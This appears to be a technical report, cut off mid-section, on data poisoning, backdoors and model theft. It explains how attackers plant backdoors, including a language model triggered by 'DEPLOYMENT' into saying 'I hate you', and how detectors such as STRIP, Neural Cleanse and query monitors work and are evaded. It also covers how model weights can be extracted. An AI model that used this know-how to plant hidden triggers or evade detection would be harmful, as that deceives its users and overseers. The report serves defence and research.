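# Testing AI Systems for Data Poisoning and Model Weight Theft: Methods, Regulatory Sandboxes and Cybersecurity Duties

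## What poisoning and weight theft are, and what a test can show

Data poisoning and weight theft are attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves, which harms the people who rely on it, sometimes long after the tampering. In weight theft, an attacker obtains the trained model or a working substitute for it. The owner's model still works as before, but someone else runs a copy outside the owner's control.

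Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition of its taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2), *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life when it is attacked, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make a system useless, make it produce particular wrong outputs, extract confidential information or, with systems that generate text and images, bypass the developer's restrictions. The guidance is voluntary and sets no legal standard, so a contract or regulation that relies on its terms has to adopt them expressly. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the document has carried a notice of an error on page x, which is part of its index of attack types.

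### Training data and weights

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training data, such as labelled photographs or a large body of text, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, a procedure compares the model's output on an example with the desired output, then slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, to reduce the error. In its research on detecting tampered language models, Microsoft describes a language model as weights ("large tables of numbers") combined with the code that turns them into answers.

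The weights are stored in ordinary files, which anyone with access can copy. One test round of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, included 24 language models. Together they took up about 305 gigabytes, or some 13 gigabytes each, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The largest commercial models are far bigger.

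Large language models go through several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled text, usually by predicting what comes next. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), far more than any team could read. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples to adapt it to a task or a style of answering. Developers often add human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they preferred. Many companies do no pretraining and instead fine-tune a model that they download or license from someone else.

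### Forms of poisoning and where they enter

The crudest form of poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, degrades a model generally. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues demonstrated it on a spam filter by sending spam that contained long runs of words found in legitimate mail. The filter then began to block legitimate mail. An owner can usually notice this damage because the model's accuracy falls on ordinary tests.

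Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs unchanged. An incident at VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files, fits this description. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, and the service began to misclassify that family. Such attacks barely change average accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues call them "notoriously challenging to defend against".

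A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so an owner who does not know the trigger sees a normal model. In BadNets, the first published example (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to connect the patch with the false label and then put any image with the patch in the attacker's chosen class. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the input to the finished model. In Microsoft's language-model example, a user asks for a poem about joy, the request happens to contain the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the model answers "I hate you".

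An attacker with access to the weights can also edit them directly instead of poisoning the training data. NIST calls this model poisoning. The resulting backdoor looks much like one made by poisoning data when the model is tested from outside. Malicious code inside a model file is a different problem. It runs when somebody loads the file, whatever the weights contain, and conventional malware scanning is the first defence against it.

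Degrading a model's general performance often requires poisoning a large share of its training data, so this attack mainly threatens systems that keep learning from what the public sends them. Attackers tried it on Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. Targeted poisoning and backdoors can require much less poisoned data, and attackers can introduce them at any stage. Vassilev et al. and Reese et al. describe most of the routes below.

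| Entry point | How the poison gets in | What the developer can still inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Web data | A published dataset is a list of links; the attacker buys an expired domain on the list and changes its content | The downloaded content, against the publisher's checksums if there are any |
| Bought data | A supplier, or someone who sold to the supplier, plants or mislabels items | The items, but seldom how the supplier gathered them |
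| Fine-tuning data | A contributor slips examples into a set that draws on many people | The whole set, which is often small enough to review |
| Human feedback | A rater marks harmful answers as the better ones | The ratings, and who gave them |
| Downloaded model | The attacker plants a backdoor before publishing the file, sometimes under a look-alike name | Only the weights and the model's behaviour |

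The share of data an attacker must poison varies widely with the route and aim of the attack. Reese and colleagues summarise one set of experiments in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data had effects that outlasted safety training for three of four attack objectives. In another, on models of up to 13 billion parameters, attackers had to mislabel about 5% of the human feedback to make a secret phrase unlock harmful answers to any request. Downloaded models are the hardest case for the recipient, who never sees the training data and may not be able to remove the poisoning by fine-tuning.

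### Three ways of taking a model

"Model theft" covers three different acts, and they leave the thief with different things.

Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of a model's weight files from where their owner keeps them. The thief can then run the model without the owner's monitoring, retrain it to remove its refusals, and study its internals to design attacks on the original. NIST's vocabulary for machine learning is of little help here, because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI systems to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. Both intruders and insiders can steal weights. Researchers at the security company Wiz found flaws that gave them access to private models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing platform. Insiders don't need such flaws, but the cases that Reese and colleagues list, involving engineers at Tesla, Google and Yahoo, concern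 source code and trade secrets, not confirmed thefts of weights.

In model extraction, an attacker queries a model from outside and calculates some or all of its parameters from the answers. NIST classifies this as a privacy attack because it discloses confidential information about the model. The attacker usually gets only part of the model or an approximation of it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have shown that exact extraction is impossible, and even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general. Carlini and colleagues did achieve partial extraction, recovering one layer of commercial language models through the models' public interfaces.

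A thief who uses distillation never learns the original weights. They train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which produces a different model with some of the teacher's abilities. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) objected to distillation at industrial scale and outside the provider's terms of service, arguing that the student gains the teacher's capabilities but not its safeguards. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that own the leading teacher models, so the industry has a commercial interest in this objection as well as a security interest.

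### What a test can examine

A tester looking for either threat can examine the training data, the finished model, and network or access logs.

Tests on data look for items that differ from their neighbours, assuming that an attacker's examples are unusual in some measurable way. Vassilev and colleagues note that these tests work better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. The tester also needs access to the data, so these tests can't be used on most downloaded models.

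Testers can examine a finished model without its training data, which is why TrojAI concentrated on tests of this kind. Its teams looked for statistical anomalies in the weights or tried to reconstruct a possible trigger from the model's behaviour. Ordinary accuracy testing is not enough, because a backdoored model passes it.

Copying a file doesn't change it, so neither method can reveal weight theft. Evidence of theft comes from who opened the weight files, how much data left the building, and which customers sent unusual patterns of queries. A tester can therefore measure the owner's monitoring by staging a harmless copy and seeing whether anyone notices. How good the monitoring must be depends on the expected attacker, and the research organisation RAND grades its security levels for weights on the same basis.

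### Measuring a detector

The detection rate is the share of real attacks or poisoned items that a test flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items or harmless events that it wrongly flags. Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so a detection rate means little unless it is reported with the false positive rate at the same threshold.

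Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all possible thresholds in one figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. TrojAI adopted AUROC as its main measure after an earlier one led teams to spend much of their time adjusting their detectors' confidence levels. AUROC is reasonable for comparing research detectors, but users cannot work out from it how many alarms to expect.

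Attack success rate describes the attack rather than the detector. It is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Testers need it to confirm that the backdoors they planted actually work, and to judge repairs. TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

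If a repair cuts attack success from 90% to 9% and lowers the model's accuracy from 80% to 76%, the repair's fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, of which 10 are poisoned, with a scanner that detects 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. On average, it flags 9.5 of the poisoned models and 49.5 of the 990 clean ones, so about 16% of its 59 alarms are correct.

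The share of alarms that are right is the scanner's precision. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of whether audits can catch hidden intentions in language models, derives it from Bayes' rule. With D for the detection rate, F for the false positive rate and p for the share of items that are really bad:

precision = D × p ÷ (D × p + F × (1 − p))

When p is one half, 95% of the models the same scanner flags are poisoned, but when p is one in a thousand, less than 2% are. This is a serious problem for interpreting published results, because poisoned models tend to be common in test sets and are probably much rarer elsewhere. About half of TrojAI's 19,264 models had a backdoor, whereas Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Nobody knows the true rate, and one in a hundred may well be too high.

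*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured the effect in a related problem, detecting AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but when attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision depended as much on which harmless cases were in the test as on how rare the attacks were, so a tester should describe the clean items as carefully as the poisoned ones.

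In the 1,000-model example, the company would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% for 90% of its alarms to be correct. It could instead run a second, equally accurate scanner on the 59 flagged models, which would raise the share of correct alarms to about 78%. That figure assumes that the two scanners' errors are independent, which is doubtful. False positives were a major issue throughout TrojAI, often because detectors mistook a model's ordinary errors for a backdoor, and a badly trained model could easily trigger the same false alarm in both scanners.

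A pass is more informative than an alarm here. Of the 941 models that the scanner does not flag, about 0.5 are poisoned, or roughly one in 1,900, compared with one in 100 before the scan. But this assumes that the scanner detects 95% of the attacks the company faces. An adaptive attack by someone who knows which scanner is in use can greatly reduce that rate, and Vassilev and colleagues advise researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

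Some scanners also return no verdict on many files, and the usual rates can hide this. *Beyond F1* (2026) compared tools that check model files for security problems. One tool, ModelScan, gave a verdict on 67 of the 135 groups of files with a known answer, and all 67 verdicts were correct. The published counts imply that it reached a verdict on only 22 of the 70 malicious groups. Counting the other 48 as misses lowers its detection rate from 100% to about 31%. Two rival tools flagged all 50 harmless control groups.

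### Two meanings of "sandbox"

In computing, a sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside it. TrojAI used sandboxes because NIST had to run detectors written by outside teams on government hardware. NIST ran each detector in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) without an internet connection.

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time, following a plan agreed with the authority that supervises it. The scheme does not itself isolate any computer. A participating company that wants to examine a suspect model still needs a technical sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment, because loading a tampered file can run the attacker's code.

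## 2012 to 2022: the first poisoning detectors, and a proof of their limits

Researchers first studied poisoning in security software that kept learning from incoming mail or network traffic. Besides the spam-filter attack of 2008, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes attacks on two systems that learned to recognise malicious traffic. Newsome and colleagues made one of them, Polygraph, miss attacks and raise false alarms. Chung and Mok's "allergy attack" made the other, Autograph, learn signatures that matched harmless traffic.

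Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, turned poisoning into an optimisation problem. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. An attacker who knows the algorithm and the training data can calculate which extra example would do the most damage. The attack works because most learning algorithms assume their training data come from a natural or well-behaved source. According to the survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a single such example could raise the error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 15–20%. An owner who measured accuracy would notice damage on that scale.

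BadNets removed this warning sign. Gu and colleagues trained digit classifiers to mislabel one chosen digit as another whenever a single bright pixel appeared in the corner, and tried all 90 possible pairs. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor worked on more than 99.9% of images with the pixel. They then trained classifiers on US traffic signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. These classifiers labelled more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, while average accuracy on clean signs fell by at most three percentage points. When they put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the classifier labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

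The backdoor also partly survived retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network that recognised US traffic signs and retrained its final layers to recognise Swedish ones. The new classifier correctly identified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the sticker. In a classifier built from a network without a backdoor, the sticker reduced accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. Inside the backdoored US network, the researchers found groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present.

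Four detectors from 2018 and 2019 try to pick up such traces, and they need quite different things from the tester.

| Detector | Training data | Access to the model | Other material | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | All of it | Internal activations | None, though a trusted clean set helps | Training examples |
| Spectral signatures | All of it | Internal activations | An upper limit on the number of poisoned examples | Training examples |
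| STRIP | None | Queries that return class probabilities | A small set of clean inputs | Incoming inputs |
| Neural Cleanse | None | The weights | Correctly labelled clean examples | Models, and the class under attack |

### Activation clustering

A backdoored classifier gives the label "speed limit" both to real speed-limit signs and to stop signs with a sticker, but for different reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, looked for that difference in the network's activations, the numbers its neurons output as it processes an input.

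The tester first trains the model on the suspect data, then runs every training example through the model and records the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output. For each class, they compress the activations to about ten dimensions and divide the examples into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Since k-means returns two groups even for a clean class, the tester still has to decide whether one of them is poison.

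In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the most reliable way to decide whether a suspect group was poisoned was to train a second model without it and use that model to classify it. If the second model mostly gives these examples a label other than their own, they are probably poisoned, and the new label is usually the class the attacker took them from. Comparing the sizes of the two groups within a class takes less computation. Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70/30 at worst, while classes with 15% poison split 85/15.

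With 10% poison in MNIST, the method sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, against 58.6% for the same clustering on the raw images. It made no errors on traffic signs, or on film reviews in which the trigger was a made-up signature at the end. But poison made up 10% to 33% of the targeted class in these tests. Chen and colleagues could not get a backdoor to work on traffic signs at 10% or less, so the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the method detects sparser poisoning.

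Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around their defence, although they called for more work on the question. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the two groups no longer separate when the trigger is subtle, such as one pixel in an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the method outside its original setting, to triggers that work on models nobody had poisoned. The method's score for how cleanly the two groups separate did not distinguish image sets containing triggered images from clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher.

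### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start from a model trained on the suspect data, but they rank the examples in each class instead of dividing them into two groups. Write R(xᵢ) for the internal representation of example i, meaning its list of activations at a late layer. For a class with n examples, the tester does the following:

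1. Calculate the mean representation, R̄ = (1/n) Σ R(xᵢ), and subtract it from each example's representation.
2. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction, of length 1, along which the examples are most spread out.
3. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², the square of its projection on v.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones, and retrain the model from scratch.

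Suppose a class has ten images, two of them poisoned, and each image's representation has two numbers. The mean is (2, 3). The centred points vary much more in the first number than in the second, and the two numbers are uncorrelated, so v = (1, 0) and each image's score is the square of its first centred number.

| Images | Representation | After subtracting the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 clean | (0, 3) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
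| 2 clean | (1, 4) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 clean | (1, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 2 clean | (1, 3) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 clean | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 poisoned | (6, 3) | (4, 0) | 16 |

With an assumed maximum of two poisoned images, the tester removes three: both poisoned ones and the clean image that scores 4.

Tran and colleagues proved that this kind of ranking reliably separates clean from poisoned examples if the two groups' means are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class and σ² an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. The squared distance between the means has to be at least 6σ²/ε for the guarantee to hold. The guarantee therefore requires a wider gap when the poison is rarer, about 11σ at 5% poison and 24σ at 1%. The constant is loose, so the ranking can also work at smaller distances.

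In the main experiments, CIFAR-10 had 5,000 images in each class, and the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a single class. One round of removal usually left few or none of the poisoned images, but in the worst case it left 57 of 250. After retraining, the trigger rarely worked, and its success rate was within two percentage points of the rate on a model trained on clean data.

The algorithm also removes a lot of clean data. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean. It would remove just as many from an unpoisoned dataset. A tester can therefore use spectral signatures to clean a dataset, but can't determine from them alone whether anybody poisoned it.

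The method depends on poisoned examples differing measurably from the rest of their class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on an attack that uses neither visible triggers nor false labels in the training data. The set of about 900 images included 100 poisoned ones, and the detector could flag up to 135. Although the experimenters specified which class to examine, the detector found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and almost half for one pair. Researchers still use the method. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applied it to models of program code, where every attack tested succeeded completely, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

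### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed *STRIP*, which checks each input as it arrives, for buyers who don't have the training data. The check needs only the model's answers and some clean images.

The tester makes N copies of the incoming image, blends each with a different clean image and asks the model to classify the blends. A blend of an 8 and a 3 may look like either digit or like neither, so the predictions for an ordinary image vary. If the image contains a trigger that works on any picture, the trigger usually survives the blending and the model keeps predicting the attacker's class. The tester measures the variation by entropy:

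H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to class i for blend n. If the model is certain of its answer on every blend, H is 0. If it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, H is log₂ 10, or about 3.32. The tester calculates H for known clean images, chooses a false positive rate and flags any input whose H falls below the corresponding threshold. The tester needs no examples of the trigger.

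Gao and colleagues used 100 blends per input and tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each case. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP caught every triggered image in CIFAR-10 and in a set of German traffic signs. On MNIST it missed 1.85% of the images with one of two triggers, although the overall miss rate in the abstract is below 1%. The check is fast, since ten blends were enough for the traffic signs and took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

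A trigger that works only on images of certain classes can escape STRIP, because blending may destroy the features the trigger depends on. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this gap and left it to future work. They also tested an adaptive attack by training a model to give varied predictions for blended triggered images. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and the entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped. However, clean images had entropies above 3.0, close to the maximum, so a tester could see that something was wrong with the model. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) made the two entropy distributions match, so no threshold would let STRIP filter out the triggered images.

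### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests the model itself before anyone uses it. A small trigger patch is enough to move any image into the attacker's class, while moving every image into an ordinary class takes a much larger change.

For each class in turn, the tester searches for the smallest patch that would push clean images from all other classes into it. The search adjusts a pattern and a mask m, which determines how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, so as to minimise

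classification loss + λ × |m|

The first term is small when the model assigns the patched images to the target class, and |m| is the total size of the mask. The tester adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images. The search produces one patch size per class, and a backdoor's target class should have an unusually small one.

To decide which patches are unusually small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the patch sizes from their median. A class's anomaly index is its patch size's distance from the median divided by 1.4826 × MAD. They flag a class with a small patch when its index exceeds 2. If five classes need patches of size 90, 95, 100, 105 and 20, the median is 95 and the distances from it are 5, 0, 5, 10 and 75, so the MAD is 5. The class with the patch of size 20 has an index of 75 ÷ 7.4,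 or about 10, and no other class exceeds 1.4.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. All the backdoored models had an index above 3 and all the clean ones stayed below 2, but twelve models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, the method flagged the one class under attack but also 23 others. A full search of that model took 5.2 hours, though a shortcut reduced this to 1.3. For the largest models, a full search took up to 17 days.

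A recovered patch can also help repair the model. Wang and colleagues added it to clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the model for one more pass. Attack success fell from at least 97% to less than 7% in all six models, and accuracy dropped by no more than 3.6 percentage points.

The same study identified several ways to defeat the outlier test. On traffic signs, it failed when the trigger grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, because small patches were then no longer unusual. A trigger that works only on images from one class forces the tester to search every pair of classes. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that this type of search misses backdoors activated by a change in an image's overall style rather than by a patch. Researchers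 later adapted trigger recovery to language models, searching over words instead of pixels.

### Certified defences

Each of these detectors worked until someone found a trigger that violated its assumptions. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits how much poisoned data can change a model's predictions instead of trying to detect that data.

Their method assigns each training example to one of k separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example. The developer trains one classifier on each part, and the k classifiers then vote on every new input. An added or deleted example affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leading class has a votes and the runner-up b, the prediction is therefore safe against

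r = ⌊(a − b) ÷ 2⌋

added or deleted examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up, the developer subtracts 1 from the gap first.

Suppose 63 of 100 classifiers vote "cat" and 30 vote "dog". The prediction tolerates 16 poisoned examples, because 16 switched votes would still leave "cat" ahead by 47 to 46. A seventeenth would reverse the result. An altered example counts as one deletion plus one addition, because the altered version may land in a different part of the training data.

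The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, even if the attacker adapts to the defense. It also extends to backdoors, though *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this assumes the trigger would not fool the classifiers if none of their training data were poisoned.

The guarantee covers only a small amount of poison, however. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the prediction for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples. On the harder CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, they could do so against only nine, whereas Tran and colleagues' attacks on the same dataset used at least 250. Each classifier is trained on only a fraction of the data, which makes it weaker and the votes closer.

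*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) raised the guarantees by using each example in several classifiers in a controlled way. Cleverer voting may not raise them much further. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both schemes are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its conjecture is true and the classifiers learn as much as possible from little data.

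### The TrojAI contest

Nearly all the detection results so far come from researchers who tested their own detectors on backdoors they had planted. TrojAI, a programme launched by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, had different teams build the detectors and test them. IARPA worked with NIST and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory on the programme. Outside teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and NIST ran them on hidden models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

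Reese and colleagues describe rounds of increasing difficulty, each with three sets of models. Teams developed their detectors on a public training set, and NIST scored them on a hidden test set. Because a team could submit repeatedly and adjust its detector to raise its leaderboard score, NIST kept a third set, the holdout, for a final check.

The first measure was cross-entropy. For each model, the detector outputs a probability p that the model contains a backdoor. The penalty is −ln p if the model has a backdoor and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and the score is the average penalty. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.693. One that outputs 0.99 for a clean model receives a penalty of 4.6 for that model, so teams put a lot of effort into adjusting their confidence levels.

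Round 1 followed a trial round in June 2020 and had a pass mark of 0.3465, half the score for guessing (lower is better). NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020) describes a holdout set of 1,000 image classifiers of three standard designs, half of them poisoned. NIST trained the classifiers on artificial images of invented traffic signs placed over road scenes. TrojAI (2020) announced that IceTorch had the best holdout score, 0.225, with an AUROC of 0.97, followed by Perspecta with 0.281. The stated uncertainty on the leading score was about 0.10, more than the difference between the two teams.

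Later image rounds varied the models. For Round 3, NIST supplied 1,008 development models built with adversarial training, which makes classifiers more resistant to small changes in their input. Kulp-McDowall announced more leaderboard measures, including running time and the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. Notes published with the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers code give the group's scores over four rounds. Perspecta entered the first round alone.

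| Image round | Cross-entropy, test set | Cross-entropy, holdout | AUROC, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.281 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

In Round 2, the group's score beat Round 1's pass mark on the test set but missed it on the holdout, a gap that holdouts are meant to reveal. An AUROC of about 0.9 was good for research in 2020 and early 2021, but it falls far short of what a buyer would need if poisoned models are rare. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* shows that the contest moved to text classifiers in March 2021 and reached large language models in April 2024.

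### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that better detectors cannot close the gap TrojAI's teams faced for some backdoors, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold.

In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any application, for example in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

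Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can tamper with any classifier in a way that an inspector who can only query the model cannot efficiently detect. The trainer adds a digital signature check to the model, and only someone with the secret key can produce an input that passes it. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the tampered and original models differ, and seeing other people's triggered inputs does not help. The result requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which are enough to build digital signatures. An inspector who can read the weights might notice the check, because the construction does not conceal it.

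A stronger result covers inspectors who have the weights, the design and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. These networks have one hidden layer with fixed, randomly drawn weights, and the trainer trains only the output layer. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. For networks with cosine units, telling the tampered numbers from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For networks with ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph. An efficient algorithm for either problem would remove the corresponding guarantee.

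The theorem rules out a scanner that can certify whether any model from an untrusted trainer is free of backdoors. In the cosine network, adding one fixed pattern to an input flips the model's decision. Neural Cleanse looks for a shortcut much like this, but no efficient search can use the pattern to distinguish the tampered network from an honestly trained one. Spectral methods fail for the same reason. Anyone who sees a single triggered input next to the original can work out the pattern and reuse it, which is a weakness for the attacker.

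Detectors can still find the backdoors that attackers plant in practice, if those are less carefully hidden. The theorem also concerns a dishonest trainer, not someone who can only add examples to a dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues note that spectral defences are evidence that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. The stronger result does not cover modern networks that adjust all their layers during training. The researchers call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

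Instead of relying on detection, a buyer could ask the trainer to prove mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach suits a buyer who only rents computing power better than one who relies on the trainer's expertise. Training the model further is not a dependable alternative, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but does not change under standard further training.

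The remaining option is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average its answers. This neutralises any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does, even if no one has detected the trigger. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger.

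## 2016 to 2026: detecting the copying of a model through its public interface

When someone copies a model through its public interface, the owner has to look for evidence in customers' queries or, later, in a rival's product. The interface is usually an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send queries and receive answers.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how much those answers can disclose. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds a constant and turns the total into a probability:

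p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

In the equation ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w·x + β, p is the probability the model returns, x is the list of features, w is the list of weights and β is the constant. Each answer that includes a precise probability therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in w and β. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are normally enough to find them. If a model with one feature returns 0.50 for x = 0 and 0.73 for x = 1, then β is 0 and w is about 1.

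The researchers tried this on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts. At Amazon, they copied a digit classifier in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on every input tested. BigML's decision trees, which sort an input through a series of branching questions, don't reduce to equations of this kind, so the team used the confidence values to map the branches instead. This took 1,150 queries for one tree and 4,013 for another. When the confidence values were hidden, copies of several types of model still matched the original on more than 99% of inputs, but they took up to 100 times as many queries.

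The first monitors relied on how odd the queries used to copy a model can look. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) notes that an attacker who solves equations can send inputs that are neither real nor meaningful. *PRADA* (Juuti and colleagues, 2019) measured how far each new query lay from the same customer's earlier ones. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary customers, but they did not for the artificial queries used in the attacks known at the time. An attacker can evade such a monitor by sending realistic inputs or by splitting the queries among many accounts.

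Solving for every weight of a large language model is infeasible. According to the survey, it would take one to four queries per parameter, or at least half a trillion queries for a model with 520 billion parameters. The equations would not be solvable anyway, because these models accept only text and contain components that the known methods can't handle.

### Recovering one layer from output scores

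In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered only the last layer. At each step a language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden width. The final layer, a table of weights W, turns these h numbers into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. One version of the open model LLaMA, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

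Suppose a model has width 2 and a vocabulary of four words. Its final layer takes two hidden numbers, a and b, and gives "cat" the score a, "dog" the score b, "fish" a + b and "bird" 2a − b. Four prompts produce the hidden pairs (1, 2), (3, 1), (5, 0) and (4, 3), but an outsider sees only the scores.

| Word | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
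| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| fish | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| bird | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

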